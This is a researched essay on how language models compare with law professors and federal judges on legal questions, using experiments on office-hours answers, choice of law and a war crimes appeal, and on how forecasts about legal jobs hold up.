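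A better test uses the professors' labels, which marked seven questions as depending on a vague standard and three as lacking a clear rule or precedent. In one of the seven, an aunt promises her nephew a monthly stipend if he quits his part-time job to study. Whether the promise binds her depends on whether he gave her something in exchange, and lawyers can argue both sides. Answering these ten questions comes close to judgment in the strict sense. The AI answers beat the professors' on them too, and the result did not differ significantly from that on the clear questions. Ten questions can't rule out a modest difference, but if professors had a large advantage on open questions, some sign of it should have appeared.

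The three-minute limit might have hidden an advantage for the professors on open questions. An expert may remember the rule on counteroffers at once but need fifteen minutes to work out what is wrong with the usual defence of a doctrine. The limit could also have hurt the professors more on questions about particular cases, because those who couldn't look anything up had to remember the facts. Without a second group of professors who had more time, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

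In Stanford Law School's interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, Nyarko said he finds the division between judgment for humans and structured tasks for models too sharp. He thinks people can turn some, but not all, of what lawyers call judgment into a structured process that models handle well. The results by question type support the claim that some judgment can be structured this way, but they provide little evidence on whether some cannot, because all 40 questions were short enough to answer in a paragraph.

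### Haste and length

The researchers wanted quick answers from the professors, and suggested that they imagine a long line of students and an important faculty meeting about to start. They defend the limits as realistic, since students usually get answers from professors this way. The results barely changed when they excluded the 14 answers from professors who had said that they didn't teach the topic or had needed to do research. That check addresses unfamiliar questions but not haste, which affected all the answers. The 75% comes from a comparison with hurried answers, and a professor with an hour and a library would presumably do better.

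The participants don't seem weaker than law professors in general. Professors from the 14 top-ranked law schools made up 38% of participants, compared with 22% of everyone invited, and all but one participant had tenure.

Length is a more serious problem. The researchers gave the models a target length, but a professor in a hurry could stop after two sentences, and the judges liked longer answers. Salinas and colleagues scored every answer on seven surface features: length, structure, readability, confident wording, qualifications, references to legal authority, and teaching devices such as questions back to the student. Length predicted success best. If two answers were otherwise equal, one that was longer by a standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) would win about 65% of the time.

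Answers that were easier to read or had more teaching devices did worse, which is evidence that the judges weren't simply rewarding smooth, friendly prose. The models also won more often than the seven style features together predicted, and Salinas and colleagues conclude that some of the models' advantage came from content. That seems likely, but the features are only counts of words and punctuation, and an answer can sound authoritative in ways they don't measure.

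Nyarko's explanation is that the AI answers were more complete. They covered edge cases and exceptions to exceptions, whereas the professors tended to go straight to the point. The lawyers in the Vals AI studies also lost marks for less complete answers. A fuller answer may state the law better, but a confused first-year student may not need that detail, and the judges were contracts experts who already understood the rules.

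### What peer preference measures

Experts' preferences are a useful measure of answer quality only if the experts share a standard. Salinas and colleagues checked how often two professors chose the same answer when they saw the same pair, one by Gemini and one by a colleague. The professors agreed on about 77% of the policy questions, 68% of those on cases and code, and 65% of the doctrine questions and hypotheticals.

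The researchers compared these figures with the lowest agreement possible given the AI's win rate, which is a lenient test. Two judges who each picked the AI at random three times in four would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Agreement on hypotheticals and doctrine was therefore hardly better than chance after accounting for the shared preference for AI. Agreement on policy was clearly better, which is surprising because policy questions have the fewest settled answers. Professors may disagree about whether a rule is wise and still recognise a good discussion of it. They may also all prefer longer discussions.

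A study of practising lawyers shows how hard those two explanations are to separate. In *JudgmentBench*, which Nyarko also worked on, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 do 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality, from intermediate to excellent. Fifty-one lawyers then judged the results, sometimes by scoring them with an expert-written rubric and sometimes by choosing the better of two. When choosing, they preferred the version meant to be better 67% of the time, while their rubric scores put it ahead 54% of the time, where 50% is chance. Choosing also took less than half as long.

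Better versions tended to be longer, though. Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths, asked lawyers to compare again, and estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the amount by which the lawyers' preferences exceeded chance. They note that good legal work may be longer because it covers more, so a preference for length isn't necessarily bias. Still, the 75% in the professors' study is hard to interpret because nobody repeated that study with the lengths reversed.

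Another weakness is how quickly the judges worked. In trial runs, a comparison took about 45 seconds once a judge had settled in. Reading two 90-word answers takes most of that time, so judges would catch obvious errors but might miss subtle ones. Experts can also easily miss mistakes outside their specialty. Nyarko, who teaches contracts, thought an AI-drafted charter for a company raising venture capital looked fine until a colleague who specialises in such deals called it "total trash". The professors in the study were at least judging answers on the course they teach.

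Blinding the professors was probably essential. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated documents labelled as human work more correct than documents labelled as AI work. They also generally preferred the longer of two documents. Nyarko says none of the professors reported being able to identify the AI answers, but he can't rule out that some could. If some did and disliked AI, their bias would have lowered the models' score.

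An earlier study of office hours reached the opposite conclusion. Four patent law professors asked three AI tools 185 questions about a casebook and graded the answers themselves. According to TaxProf Blog's *Can AI Hold Office Hours?*, they rated 26% of GPT-4o's answers, 14% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 31% of NotebookLM's harmful for learning, and none of them would have recommended the tools to students. The models were older, and the professors graded each answer against what they wanted from it, but they didn't grade any professors' answers the same way. The contracts professors flagged 12% of their colleagues' answers, so some of the patent results might have looked less alarming compared with professors' answers.

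Critics of the newer study mostly object to people drawing overly broad conclusions from it. Above the Law's *Did Chat GPT Just Replace Law School Office Hours* (2026) asks whether 16 professors were enough, and what students would lose if they stopped talking to the people who write their references. Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* notes that the study didn't test mentoring, client counselling or legal practice, or measure whether students learn more. Salinas and colleagues accept that the study didn't measure learning and call for classroom trials.

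Boston also questions whether professors' preferences are a good measure of quality. An answer that most professors like is likely to be close to the middle of professional opinion, but some of the best teaching and legal argument comes from people who reject the usual way of framing a question. A panel of lawyers voting in 1950 might well have preferred the conventional answer over Thurgood Marshall's argument against school segregation.

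Answering a student in office hours also leaves out much of the work of advising a client. A student who asks when a court will enforce a promise has already given the professor all the necessary information, but a lawyer would first have to question the baker to learn the facts. The professors' preferences are good evidence that a model can explain the arguments on an open question as well as an expert can on short notice, but much weaker evidence that it can choose a course of action for someone who has to live with the result.

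### Later models

The professors made their comparisons in August 2025, and newer models have since passed both Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. To extend the ranking without asking the professors for more time, Salinas and colleagues had a language model, Llama-4 Maverick, judge 42,652 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, followed by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the AI systems ranked above the average professor, including the weakest, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nyarko has since described Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 as outdated too.

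Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving a model the casebook didn't help. NotebookLM and a commercial tutor built on Gemini 2.5 Pro both had it, and both ranked well below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. In the professors' own comparisons, NotebookLM beat Gemini only 42% of the time even on questions that the casebook answers. The researchers suggest that the model already knew first-year contract law and that long documents distracted it.

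The ranking of the newest models is less certain than their lead over the professors. Before using Llama as a judge, the researchers checked its choices against those of the professors' majority, and it agreed as often as the most typical professor did. But when professors compared an AI answer with a colleague's, the majority usually preferred the AI's, so a judge that always chose the AI would also have agreed with them on most of those pairs. The check is therefore better evidence that Llama can tell a typical professor's answer from a stronger one than that it can rank two good models.

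## Federal judges and language models decide the same cases

If the baker and her landlord can't settle, a judge has to decide the case. Suppose the lease says that tenants must report leaks in writing, and the baker phoned. The landlord admits he got the call and did nothing for eleven weeks. A judge who applies the clause as written will rule against her, which lawyers call formalism. Another judge might think that result unfair and find a reason why the phone call was enough. Legal realism is the view that judges often decide this way, responding to fairness, policy and the parties as well as to the rule. Many realists also think judges should.

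Published rulings can't easily show how much a single detail affects judges' decisions, because no two cases have the same facts and most disputes end without a written opinion. Experimenters can instead give different judges the same file with one detail changed. Researchers have since used two such experiments on US federal judges to test language models, with the judges as the human baseline.

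### A war crimes appeal

In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 federal judges each had an hour to decide an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They based the appeal on the case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's highest-ranking officer, who had supported Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution also had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his help at the crimes themselves.

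Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, and others received a ruling that it was essential, which favoured reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and had joined a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His attitude after the war had no obvious bearing on the legal question. Ninety-one law students later decided the same appeal.

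Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o each of the case's four versions 25 times. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of it. The paper gives most results as gaps between groups, and the approximate percentages below are calculated from those gaps.

| Version of the case | Judges who upheld the conviction | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
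| Remorseful defendant, precedent favours upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unrepentant defendant, precedent favours upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Remorseful defendant, precedent favours reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unrepentant defendant, precedent favours reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld 93% of convictions when the defendant was unrepentant and 56% when he was remorseful. They seemed to go against precedent, upholding 65% of convictions when it favoured upholding and 86% when it favoured reversal, though Posner and Saran think the small sample may explain this. The students ignored the defendant's character and followed precedent, upholding 92% of convictions when it supported them and 60% when it did not. GPT-4o did the same, but precedent had a smaller effect, with 98% and 76% of convictions upheld.

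GPT-4o still upheld three out of four convictions when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding convictions, which is what appeal courts usually do. The only large gap between GPT-4o and the judges is in the table's first row, and the reported rates imply that only ten judges were given that version of the case.

None of the written explanations mentioned sympathy, even those of judges it apparently swayed. GPT-4o never gave reasons that supported the opposite of its recorded decision, but three judges did, possibly because of the one-hour limit.

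Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, its opinions mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed it. They also gave it Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five fictional judges with different philosophies hear the case of trapped cavers who ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would reverse the war crimes conviction. But when told to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time, and as a realist it gave only policy reasons for the rule. Sympathy made a difference only when they told GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar assessing the trial court. It then agreed more often with the remorseful man's conviction, while the judges had leaned the other way.

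Some newer models could process the whole file. Sympathy affected Llama 4 Scout's decisions but not Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro's average scores imply that it upheld nearly every conviction the precedent supported and almost none that the precedent didn't support, so it largely lacked GPT-4o's bias towards upholding.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

Critics of the first study pointed out that war crimes appeals are far from a federal judge's ordinary work. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a routine dispute that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. In the dispute, Beatrice Parker is badly hurt in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law, as the file describes it, caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. The accident happened in one of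 these states and both friends live in the other, so the judge must choose which state's law applies.

Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend deserved sympathy, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. Combining two courts, two accident sites and two choices of sympathetic party produced eight versions of the case.

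The judges had 50 minutes, both sides' arguments and the full text of every authority the arguments cited. GPT-5 received the same material in 25 runs per version and followed the law, as Klerman and Spamann defined it, in all 200. The judges did so in 32 of 61 cases (52%).

| Court | Accident in | Both lived in | Sympathetic party | Correct law | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
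| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Passenger | Kansas | 1 of 3 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Driver | Kansas | 2 of 2 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Passenger | Nebraska | 4 of 4 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Driver | Nebraska | 3 of 4 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Passenger | Nebraska | 7 of 13 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Driver | Nebraska | 9 of 12 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Passenger | Kansas | 2 of 11 |
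| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Driver | Kansas | 4 of 12 |

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law 92% of the time, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, which Posner and Saran class as non-reasoning models, got 50%, about the same as the judges. GPT-4.1 reached its 50% by always choosing the state where the friends lived, which is right under South Dakota's standard and wrong under Wyoming's rule. Newer models have replaced all of these.

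The judges did worst in the version where the court is in South Dakota, the accident happened in Nebraska, both friends lived in Kansas and the passenger is sympathetic. Parker sues Rodgers in South Dakota because Rodgers moved there after the accident.

1. A court in South Dakota uses South Dakota's test for choosing between states' laws. The test comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law.
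2. The Restatement lists four connections to weigh. The injury and the driving that caused it both point to Nebraska, while the parties' homes and the centre of their friendship point to Kansas.
3. A comment in the Restatement helps to break the tie. On damages, it says, the state where both parties live is likely to have the most significant relationship, particularly if their relationship centres there. South Dakota's supreme court had twice applied the law of the parties' shared home state.
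4. Kansas law therefore applies, and Parker receives $250,000.

GPT-5 chose Kansas law in all 25 runs. Nine of the 11 judges chose Nebraska law, which would give her three times as much.

### Were the judges wrong?

Posner and Saran doubt it, at least in South Dakota. The comment in the Restatement uses the word "likely", and other passages in the file let a court weigh further factors, including its own view of which state has the better law. They quote a judge who applied Kansas law to an accident in Kansas. Both friends had lived in Nebraska, but the car rental, the medical treatment and some inherited property were all connected to Kansas. If the standard permits that reasoning, the scoring counted a legitimate ruling as an error.

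The objection affects most of the data, since 48 of the 61 judges had South Dakota files. Under Wyoming's rule, 10 of 13 judges followed the law (77%), compared with 22 of 48 under South Dakota's standard (46%). If each of the eight versions counted equally, the judges' overall score would be 61%.

This comparison directly tests whether judgment resists automation better than simpler tasks, because the scoring stays the same while the room for judgment grows. GPT-5 led the judges by 23 percentage points under the rule and 54 under the standard. Taken at face value, this contradicts the claim, since GPT-5's lead was larger where the law left more to the judge. But some of those 54 points may reflect judges using discretion that South Dakota gives them. The two tests also differ in content, since one is based on the accident and the other on the parties' homes, and 13 judges are too few to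 measure the Wyoming figure well.

The judges' opinions weaken the defence that they were using discretion. Seventeen judges in South Dakota chose Nebraska law when both friends had lived in Kansas. Nine of them wrote that the friends lived in different states, because they counted Rodgers's later move to South Dakota. This was a plain misreading, since the test depends on where people lived at the time of the accident. Even the opinion that Posner and Saran quote as reasonable suggests that Rodgers lived in Nebraska only because he had been in prison there. Their appendix lists that remark as a factual error because, according to the file, he had lived there all his life.

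Some judges may instead have wanted Parker to get her money. Judges chose Nebraska law, which has no cap, in 23 of the 33 cases where it was correct and in 19 of the 28 where it was not, about 70% each time. Posner and Saran call this cap aversion, though they say the sample is too small to be sure of it. They note that 14 state supreme courts have struck down similar caps. In Wyoming, two judges openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the Kansas cap. None of the 17 South Dakota judges mentioned the cap.

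A legal realist could defend those judges, because fully compensating a disfigured woman is a decent aim and an open standard may allow it. But if a judge pursues that aim without saying so, an appeal court can't review that reasoning. Another passenger with the same injuries might get a stricter judge and receive a third as much.

Posner rejects the conclusion that the models are better judges. GPT-4o decided much as the law students did in the first study, and according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* (2026), he asked a lecture audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" This argument is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that professional judges outdo students at every part of the job. Students could be better at applying a precedent they are given and much worse at running a trial or telling whether a witness is lying.

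His stronger argument is that models learn from opinions and textbooks, which present judges as applying rules and leave out whatever else influenced them. A model trained on these texts would learn how judges publicly explain their decisions but not how they make them. Posner and Saran think the way judges actually decide has value, because judges who occasionally bend a rule spare the public absurd results. They discuss a 2018 study of New York bail decisions, in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a program predicting which defendants would fail to return to court could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Posner and Saran reply that few legal disputes depend on a single measurable quantity.

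They also admit that there may be no objective standard for saying whether the judges or GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal better. If so, the experiments can show that models follow stated law more consistently than judges do, but not whether that makes them better judges.

### Is the case too easy?

In both experiments the file contained the relevant authorities and arguments for each side, so nobody had to find a precedent, question a witness or decide whose story to believe. Klerman and Spamann had also fixed the correct answer in advance, so GPT-5's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would choose between two good answers. Posner and Saran accept much of this. They used experiments because the correct outcome in real cases is often unclear, and the ruling may be in a model's training text. When they asked GPT-5 where the car accident file came from, it could not identify the source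 and sometimes credited the law professor Cass Sunstein.

The case was evidently not easy for the judges, though they had no clerks and little time. The 200 runs of GPT-5 resemble asking one person the same question 200 times, so they measure how consistent GPT-5 is on this case file, not how much 200 different AI judges would vary.

Models did much worse when they had to write a full ruling for expert examiners. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik took the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears appeals over public contracts. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. The examiners, who included judges, found contradictions and invented legal provisions in the models' written work. One said Claude's ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". These models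 were weaker than GPT-5, and the examiners judged the models against what they expected of a competent candidate, which may be more than many candidates achieve.

### The same question twenty times

Legal questions on appeal often have two defensible answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 such questions from federal appeals in which one judge dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 condense each case into the facts and the best arguments for each side, and change the names so that other models wouldn't recognise the case. They then asked three models which side should win, 20 times per question, using the settings that should make answers as repeatable as possible.

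Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. o1, which was run on only 50 of the questions and at a setting that allows more randomness, changed its answer on 14. All four models are now old. The measure is strict because it counts a 19-to-1 split as unstable, just like a 10-to-10 split, and many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions were close to unanimous. Still, a litigant who asks only once may get the minority answer.

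A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. One question was whether a limit on commercial speech went no further than necessary to serve the state's interest, as the law requires. A model concluded in some runs that it met this test and in others that it did not. The models could write a defensible opinion for either side, and which one they wrote depended partly on chance.

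That may also be true of judges. Each of these cases split the panel that heard it, and a different panel might have ruled the other way. Nobody has asked a judge the same question 20 times, so we don't know whether a judge would be more consistent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the law expects judges to have reasons for the side they choose. Virginia's supreme court removed a judge, James Shull, who had settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Posner said in his lecture that for a close call, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

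GPT-5's 200 matching decisions in the car accident case don't show whether newer models are more consistent on hard questions, because that case was designed to have one answer. GPT-4o seemed consistent in the first study's averages, but 24 of its 100 decisions changed when Posner and Saran reran it with the same settings.

### What ordinary people mean by "landscaping"

American judges often have to decide what a word in a contract or statute means to ordinary people. In one case, a child hurt herself on an in-ground trampoline, and the court had to decide whether the installer's insurance for "landscaping" covered the claim. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked several chatbots what "landscaping" meant and described this in a separate opinion in 2024.

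Newsom reasoned that models learn from text ranging from novels to gossip and comment threads, and so might reflect ordinary usage better than a dictionary or one judge's intuition. A survey would be the ideal evidence, but courts seldom have one, and a model is cheap. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, whose later experiment had models infer missing contract clauses, argued that models were already good enough for many contract disputes that now call for costlier methods. Newsom would not let a model settle a case. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports that he told a debate that judges should not be "querying up ChatGPT for the answer", and he also spoke of an "ick factor".

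In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) object that language models' answers may change with small changes in the question, and that even consistent answers may measure something other than how people use words. They compare this second problem to surveying cereal buyers to find the temperature of the sun, which would be a bad method however large and careful the survey.

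Tests support the first objection, at least for older models. Jonathan Choi took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's work, generated 2,000 rewordings of each, and found that various models' answers depended heavily on the wording. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025, revised 2026), Purushothama, Min and colleagues put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models, asking about each in nine forms, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered" and "do you disagree that John is covered". The models were GPT-4, GPT-2 and versions of Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairings of model and dispute, the model gave both answers across the nine forms. Three models gave the same reply to all 138 disputes when asked the plainest form of the question.

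Some of the nine forms also confuse people, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. But even without the four forms that caused the most trouble, there was agreement in only a third of the combinations. A lawyer could exploit this by rewording a question until the model gave the answer that helped her client.

To test the second objection, Purushothama and colleagues compared the models with more than 1,300 Americans who had judged the same disputes. GPT-4 came closest, matching the majority view in 83% of disputes with the best possible reading of its probabilities. Always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%. In one dispute, an artist's bathtub cracked and the paint in it leaked through her floor. Her policy covered water escaping from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17% of people agreed.

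In a smaller test, Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the disputed text in eight federal appeals was ambiguous, and the model's answers differed from the court's half the time. Eight cases are too few to show much, and a court's ruling doesn't measure how ordinary readers understand the text.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) questions the practice of asking a model for a word's ordinary meaning, because it assumes that there is only one. If 55 people in 100 call a trampoline landscaping, the word is unclear, which is useful for a judge to know, but a simple "yes" from a model hides it.

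Language models seem to be getting less sensitive to how a question is worded. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5, with reasoning turned on, gave fairly consistent answers when the question changed form, though its answers still matched people's poorly. But judges relying on their own sense of a word may match ordinary usage no better. Martínez compared judges, lawyers and laypeople on language from decided American cases, and GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items. He concluded that models can track the popular view at least as well as the courts did.

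## Forecasts that legal judgment will stay human

Most of the well-known forecasts about legal jobs came before the experiments with judges and law professors. The forecasters worked from ratings of occupations, billing records or their own experience of the courts. An experiment can show whether a machine decides a case as well as a judge does, but forecasting jobs also requires guessing whether anyone will let the machine decide.

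### Lawyers at 3.5%, paralegals at 94%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as computerisable or not, then trained a program to reproduce those labels from nine ratings of each job, including how much originality, negotiation, persuasion and finger dexterity it needs. The program gave every occupation a probability, including the 70 they had labelled.

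| Occupation | Researchers' own label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Not computerisable | 0.035 |
| Arbitrators, mediators and conciliators | None | 0.06 |
| Judges and magistrates | Not computerisable | 0.40 |
| Judicial law clerks | Computerisable | 0.41 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | None | 0.64 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | Computerisable | 0.94 |
| Legal secretaries | None | 0.98 |

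The famous contrast between lawyers and paralegals largely repeats Frey and Osborne's own labels. Their program could depart from a label, as it did for judges and their clerks. They had labeled judges as safe from automation and clerks as at risk, but the two jobs looked almost the same on the nine ratings, and the program gave both a probability of automation near 0.4.

The gap between administrative law judges and arbitrators is even odder, since both decide disputes. It probably exists because the official category groups arbitrators with mediators, who mostly negotiate and persuade. So the ranking seems to track how much a job involves dealing with people, and is a poor guide to how hard its decisions are.

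Frey and Osborne argued that occupations requiring "subtle judgement" were increasingly open to computerisation, because an algorithm can be free of some human biases. As an example of such bias, they cited a study in which Israeli judges ruled more generously after a lunch break. They thought lawyers were safe because the job needs creative and social intelligence, not because it needs judgment. They expected computerised legal research to make lawyers more productive in the medium term.

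Frey and Osborne's timeframe was loose, at "perhaps a decade or two", or roughly 2023 to 2033. They did not predict how many jobs would be lost, and they left out future wages, regulation and public acceptance. A count of paralegals therefore can't prove them wrong. A fair test would have a machine do everything a paralegal does in a week, but the studies of office tasks cover only parts of that work.

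Stanford Law School's *Will Tech Steal Judge Jobs?* (2015) reports that Joshua Lenon of the legal software company Clio told a conference that lawyers had a 3.5% chance of losing their jobs to computers, and judges a 40.1% chance. Lenon was treating estimates about technology as forecasts of dismissals. But his conclusion that judges and clerks were more exposed than the lawyers who appear before them reverses the usual forecast, and the car accident experiment later gave it some support for cases decided on paper.

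### Thirteen per cent of the hours

In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), Dana Remus, a law professor, and Frank Levy, an economist, complained that forecasters were predicting the end of lawyers without knowing how lawyers spend their time. Remus and Levy obtained invoices that law firms had sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015, including $2.31 billion of invoices from 2014 alone. They sorted the billed hours into 13 tasks and interviewed computer scientists, software developers and lawyers about how much of each task computers could do.

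They then assumed a cut in hours for each group of tasks. The 85% cut for document review in litigation was a deliberately high guess. The 19% cut came from a study of a bank's back office and the 5% cut from a study of electronic medical records, so neither figure comes from legal work.

| Task group | First- and second-year lawyers | Partners | All lawyers | Assumed cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review in litigation | 8.5% of hours | 1.1% | 4.1% | 85% |
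| Legal analysis and strategy, drafting, research, due diligence, case administration | 34.9% | 44.7% | 39.0% | 19% |
| Legal writing, fact investigation, advising, negotiation, court work and similar | 56.3% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 5% |

These shares are for firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. Remus and Levy estimated that adopting all the technology at once would cut hours by 13%. They spread the loss over five years, or about 2.5% a year, because law firms adopt technology slowly.

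Applying the same cuts to the columns for junior lawyers and partners gives losses of about 17% and 12%, respectively. That is a small difference if judgment protects lawyers from automation. A large firm has reason to give each task to the cheapest lawyer who can do it acceptably, so seniority is a rough guide to how much judgment a task needs. Remus and Levy found no strong link between seniority and how hard a task was for computers. Computers couldn't do work that required talking to people, and junior lawyers did plenty of it, spending 13.9% of their hours investigating facts, compared with 6.7% for partners.

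The billing data cover corporate clients and leave out solo practitioners, who make up about 40% of American lawyers. The codes are also unreliable in places. Legal research, for example, accounts for only 0.5% of hours, partly because clients dislike paying for it and billing partners may move the time elsewhere.

The 13% forecast is hard to check because it assumes that the amount of legal work stays constant. Remus and Levy's broader forecast was that predictions of "imminent and widespread displacement of lawyers are premature", as quoted by Global Legal Post. It covered about a decade, to around 2027, and has been right so far. But their reasoning assumed that a computer could do a lawyer's task only if somebody could model the lawyer's thinking as a set of instructions, and language models have made that condition obsolete. They also estimated a 5% saving on legal writing, but AI products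 have since scored above lawyers on written research answers.

### "For a while"

In his report of December 31, 2023, Chief Justice Roberts predicted that "human judges will be around for a while" and, with equal confidence, that AI would significantly affect judicial work, "particularly at the trial level" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Chief Justice Roberts Touts AI in Annual Report Avoiding Ethics*, 2023). He gave no date or measure for either prediction, and it is hard to imagine what could have proved the first one wrong by now.

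SoCal Appellate's *CJ Roberts' Annual Report* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Chief Justice Roberts calls the work of appeal judges "quintessentially human". He says that many appeals require judges to decide whether a lower court abused its discretion, which depends on the facts of the case. Others require them to decide how the law should develop in a new area. He argues that AI can inform such decisions but not make them, because it relies largely on existing information.

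The point about new areas fits the forecasting studies, in which programs did well where there were many similar past cases. The order of the two courts is more doubtful. An appeal arrives as a stack of documents, which suits a language model best, while a trial judge may have to watch a witness and decide whether she is lying. Roberts may have been thinking of the routine paperwork of trial courts, in which case he could be right about that work but wrong about the decisions. Judges will also have a say in whether his forecast comes true, since he promised, as Howe notes in *AI won't displace human judges, but will affect judiciary*, that committees of the federal judiciary would consider how litigants may use AI.

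### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

AI executives have predicted much faster automation. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks done by people who work at a computer, including lawyers, within 12 to 18 months.

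Counting junior posts in 2030 will roughly test Amodei's forecast, although the word "could" makes it hard to prove wrong. Suleyman's period ends in August 2027, and the natural test is whether a client can hand over a legal matter and get it back finished without a lawyer's involvement. This is already nearly possible for simple debt claims but looks a long way off for contested deals.

Government economists expect much less change. In August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that lawyers' jobs would grow by about 4% between 2024 and 2034 and that paralegals' jobs would stay about level. Anyone will be able to check these projections against actual employment, but they cover only the number of jobs and could prove correct whether or not machines match lawyers' judgment.

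Sir Geoffrey Vos expects programs that can decide many routine cases, but partners at Canadian law firms say judgment is now in short supply. In Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026), Matthew Peters of McCarthy Tétrault recalls a document review that took one hour and would once have taken six. Drafts now arrive faster, but a senior lawyer still has to approve them. Autor, Levy and Murnane's model of routine and nonroutine work would predict this, provided the senior lawyer's approval improves the draft.

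In *AI can write like a lawyer*, a November commentary, Lecocq (2026), founder of the company Laine Neural Network, says he thinks AI will win over the profession only when its legal conclusions are reliable as well as convincingly written. He sets no date either. All these forecasters have something at stake, since Amodei and Suleyman sell the technology and the lawyers who predict that judgment will become more valuable sell their own.

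The Laboratory of Law and Artificial Intelligence's *Legal AI Predictions 2025 for the U.S.* checked 141 predictions that 68 people made about 2025, and rated 78 correct, 42 partly correct and 21 wrong. Predictions about employment scored 7.2 out of 10, while those about courts scored only 5.2. The Laboratory concluded that AI had made lawyers more efficient but that demand had also grown, leaving them as busy as before. Predictions that little will change within a year tend to score well, so this record is weak evidence about forecasts for 2035.

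### The argument in four steps

Few forecasters lay out their reasoning in full, but most forecasts that legal judgment will stay human depend on something like this:

1. Some legal work needs judgment.
2. Machines trail experts by most on that work.
3. The gap will last.
4. So people will keep doing the work.

Researchers can test whether some legal work needs judgment by giving several competent lawyers the same file and seeing whether they disagree where no rule settles the answer. In such tests, federal judges divided over the car accident, and law professors comparing the same two answers often chose differently. Disagreement slightly overstates how much judgment is involved, because some of the judges had misread where the driver lived. Still, nobody seriously disputes that some legal work needs judgment.

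Very few studies can test whether machines trail experts most on such work, because that requires measuring whether the experts' lead grows as tasks need more judgment. Vals AI's office tasks, the professors' comparisons and the car accident experiment come closest.

The only way to settle whether a gap between human and model scores lasts is to repeat the test on successive models, with the human score held fixed. On *GDPval*, the model score nearly doubled within months, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. That result doesn't show how fast the gap closed in law, but a forecaster who had treated GPT-5's score as a permanent limit in professional work would soon have been wrong. There would be better reason to expect a lasting gap in a skill that leaves few written traces, such as reading a nervous client, if several generations of models had failed to improve at it.

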